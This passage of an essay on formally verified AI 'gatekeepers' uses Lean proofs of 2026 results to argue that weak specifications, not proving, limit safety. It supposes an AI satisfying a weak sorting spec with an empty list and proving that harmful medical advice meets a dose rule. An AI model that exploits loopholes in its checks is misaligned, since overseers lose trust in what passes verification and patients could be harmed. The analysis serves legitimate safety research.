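The gatekeeper design can work well in mathematics. Mathematicians can state a theorem in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Isabelle, and let any AI system search for a proof. Lean's checker then accepts or rejects the result, whatever produced it. The check doesn't rely on a world model that could be wrong, because a theorem makes no claim about the physical world. Lean began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving programs correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity. He wrote it in response to OpenAI's solution, fully formalised in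 Lean, of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Many more results followed that autumn. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both combine the same n! products, but the determinant subtracts some of them while the permanent adds them all. Short cuts can compute the determinant with fewer additions and multiplications than a fixed power of n. The theorem establishes that, over ordinary numbers, no such short cut exists for the permanent. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls it the year's most important result in his field so far.

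Both proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify the result well beyond what a journal would normally demand (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean code for that proof is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), 87 times the length of the original seL4 proof, which took about 20 person-years.

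AI has become better at proving theorems much faster than specialists expected. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of a proof he had written. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he did not imagine AI would find the proofs as well. AI still fails on most hard problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, but that its system had solved less than a tenth of the problems it was given. A gatekeeper would have blocked the remaining attempts. But proofs about software usually need a lot of routine work and few new ideas, so they should be easier for AI than famous conjectures.

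In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT puzzles with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Froese and colleagues had relied on this hypothesis to conclude that verifiers cannot do substantially better, in the worst case, than going through a network's regions one by one. That conclusion has lost its support, but verifiers are unlikely to get faster as a result, because the new 3-SAT algorithm's running time is only slightly below exponential. Fortnow expects that it will never beat the standard methods in practice.

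A proof checker certifies only the formal statement, so somebody still has to compare that statement with the claim they care about. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) mentions that the Lean proof of the same result gives a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper. The difference is harmless here because either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis.

For software, a careless specification can make a valid proof misleading. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the numbers in the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list trivially satisfies this. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. These two conditions fully specify sorting, so any program with a valid proof that it meets them is safe to use as a sorter, and the developer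 needs to read only the conditions.

### No theorem to prove about advice

No one has written an equivalent of those two lines to define harmless advice for the patient on a blood thinner, so although AI can supply proofs, it has no statement to prove. Mathematicians, by contrast, wrote down VP ≠ VNP more than 40 years before anyone could prove it.

An AI that could instantly prove any true statement that has a proof would be able to show that "stop taking your tablets for two weeks" obeys the rule about maximum doses, and the gatekeeper would let the answer through. If the rule were that an answer must leave the patient no worse off, there would be no statement to prove until somebody chose a world model, a scale of outcomes and a baseline. A better prover doesn't help with those choices. It can even make a weak specification more dangerous, because more of the harmful answers that the specification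 allows will come with a valid proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that formalising the requirement that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm can depend on all sorts of facts. As an alternative, they consider forbidding advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful. That would avoid modelling the patient, but it would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. It would also permit harmful advice that the AI believed to be good.

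They expect AI to help write specifications as well as proofs, for example by finding cases where two proposed rules conflict. Suppose one rule bans any advice to stop a prescribed drug, and another bans advice that raises the risk of death. An AI could point out that when a patient is vomiting blood, the first rule forbids telling them to stop the drug but the second allows it. A doctor would see at once that the first rule is too strict. After many such cases, the rules would probably be much better than a committee could write unaided. But Lean cannot check whether the doctor chose correctly, or whether the AI has found every important case.

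Dickson expected AI to speed up proving but doubted that it would soon solve the problems of modelling and specification. The evidence so far fits his view. The achievements of 2026 are mostly proofs of statements that people had already made precise, and there has been no comparable progress in defining harm.

A developer can still use proofs that take little work for the software around the adviser. It should be possible to prove that the program looks up the blood-test result in the right patient's record, never shows one patient's data to another, and sends every answer through the filter before displaying it. Faults in these functions could injure people, and the properties are no harder to state than those of a firewall. But an answer that tells the patient to stop the drug for two weeks could pass through all of this software without violating any proved property.
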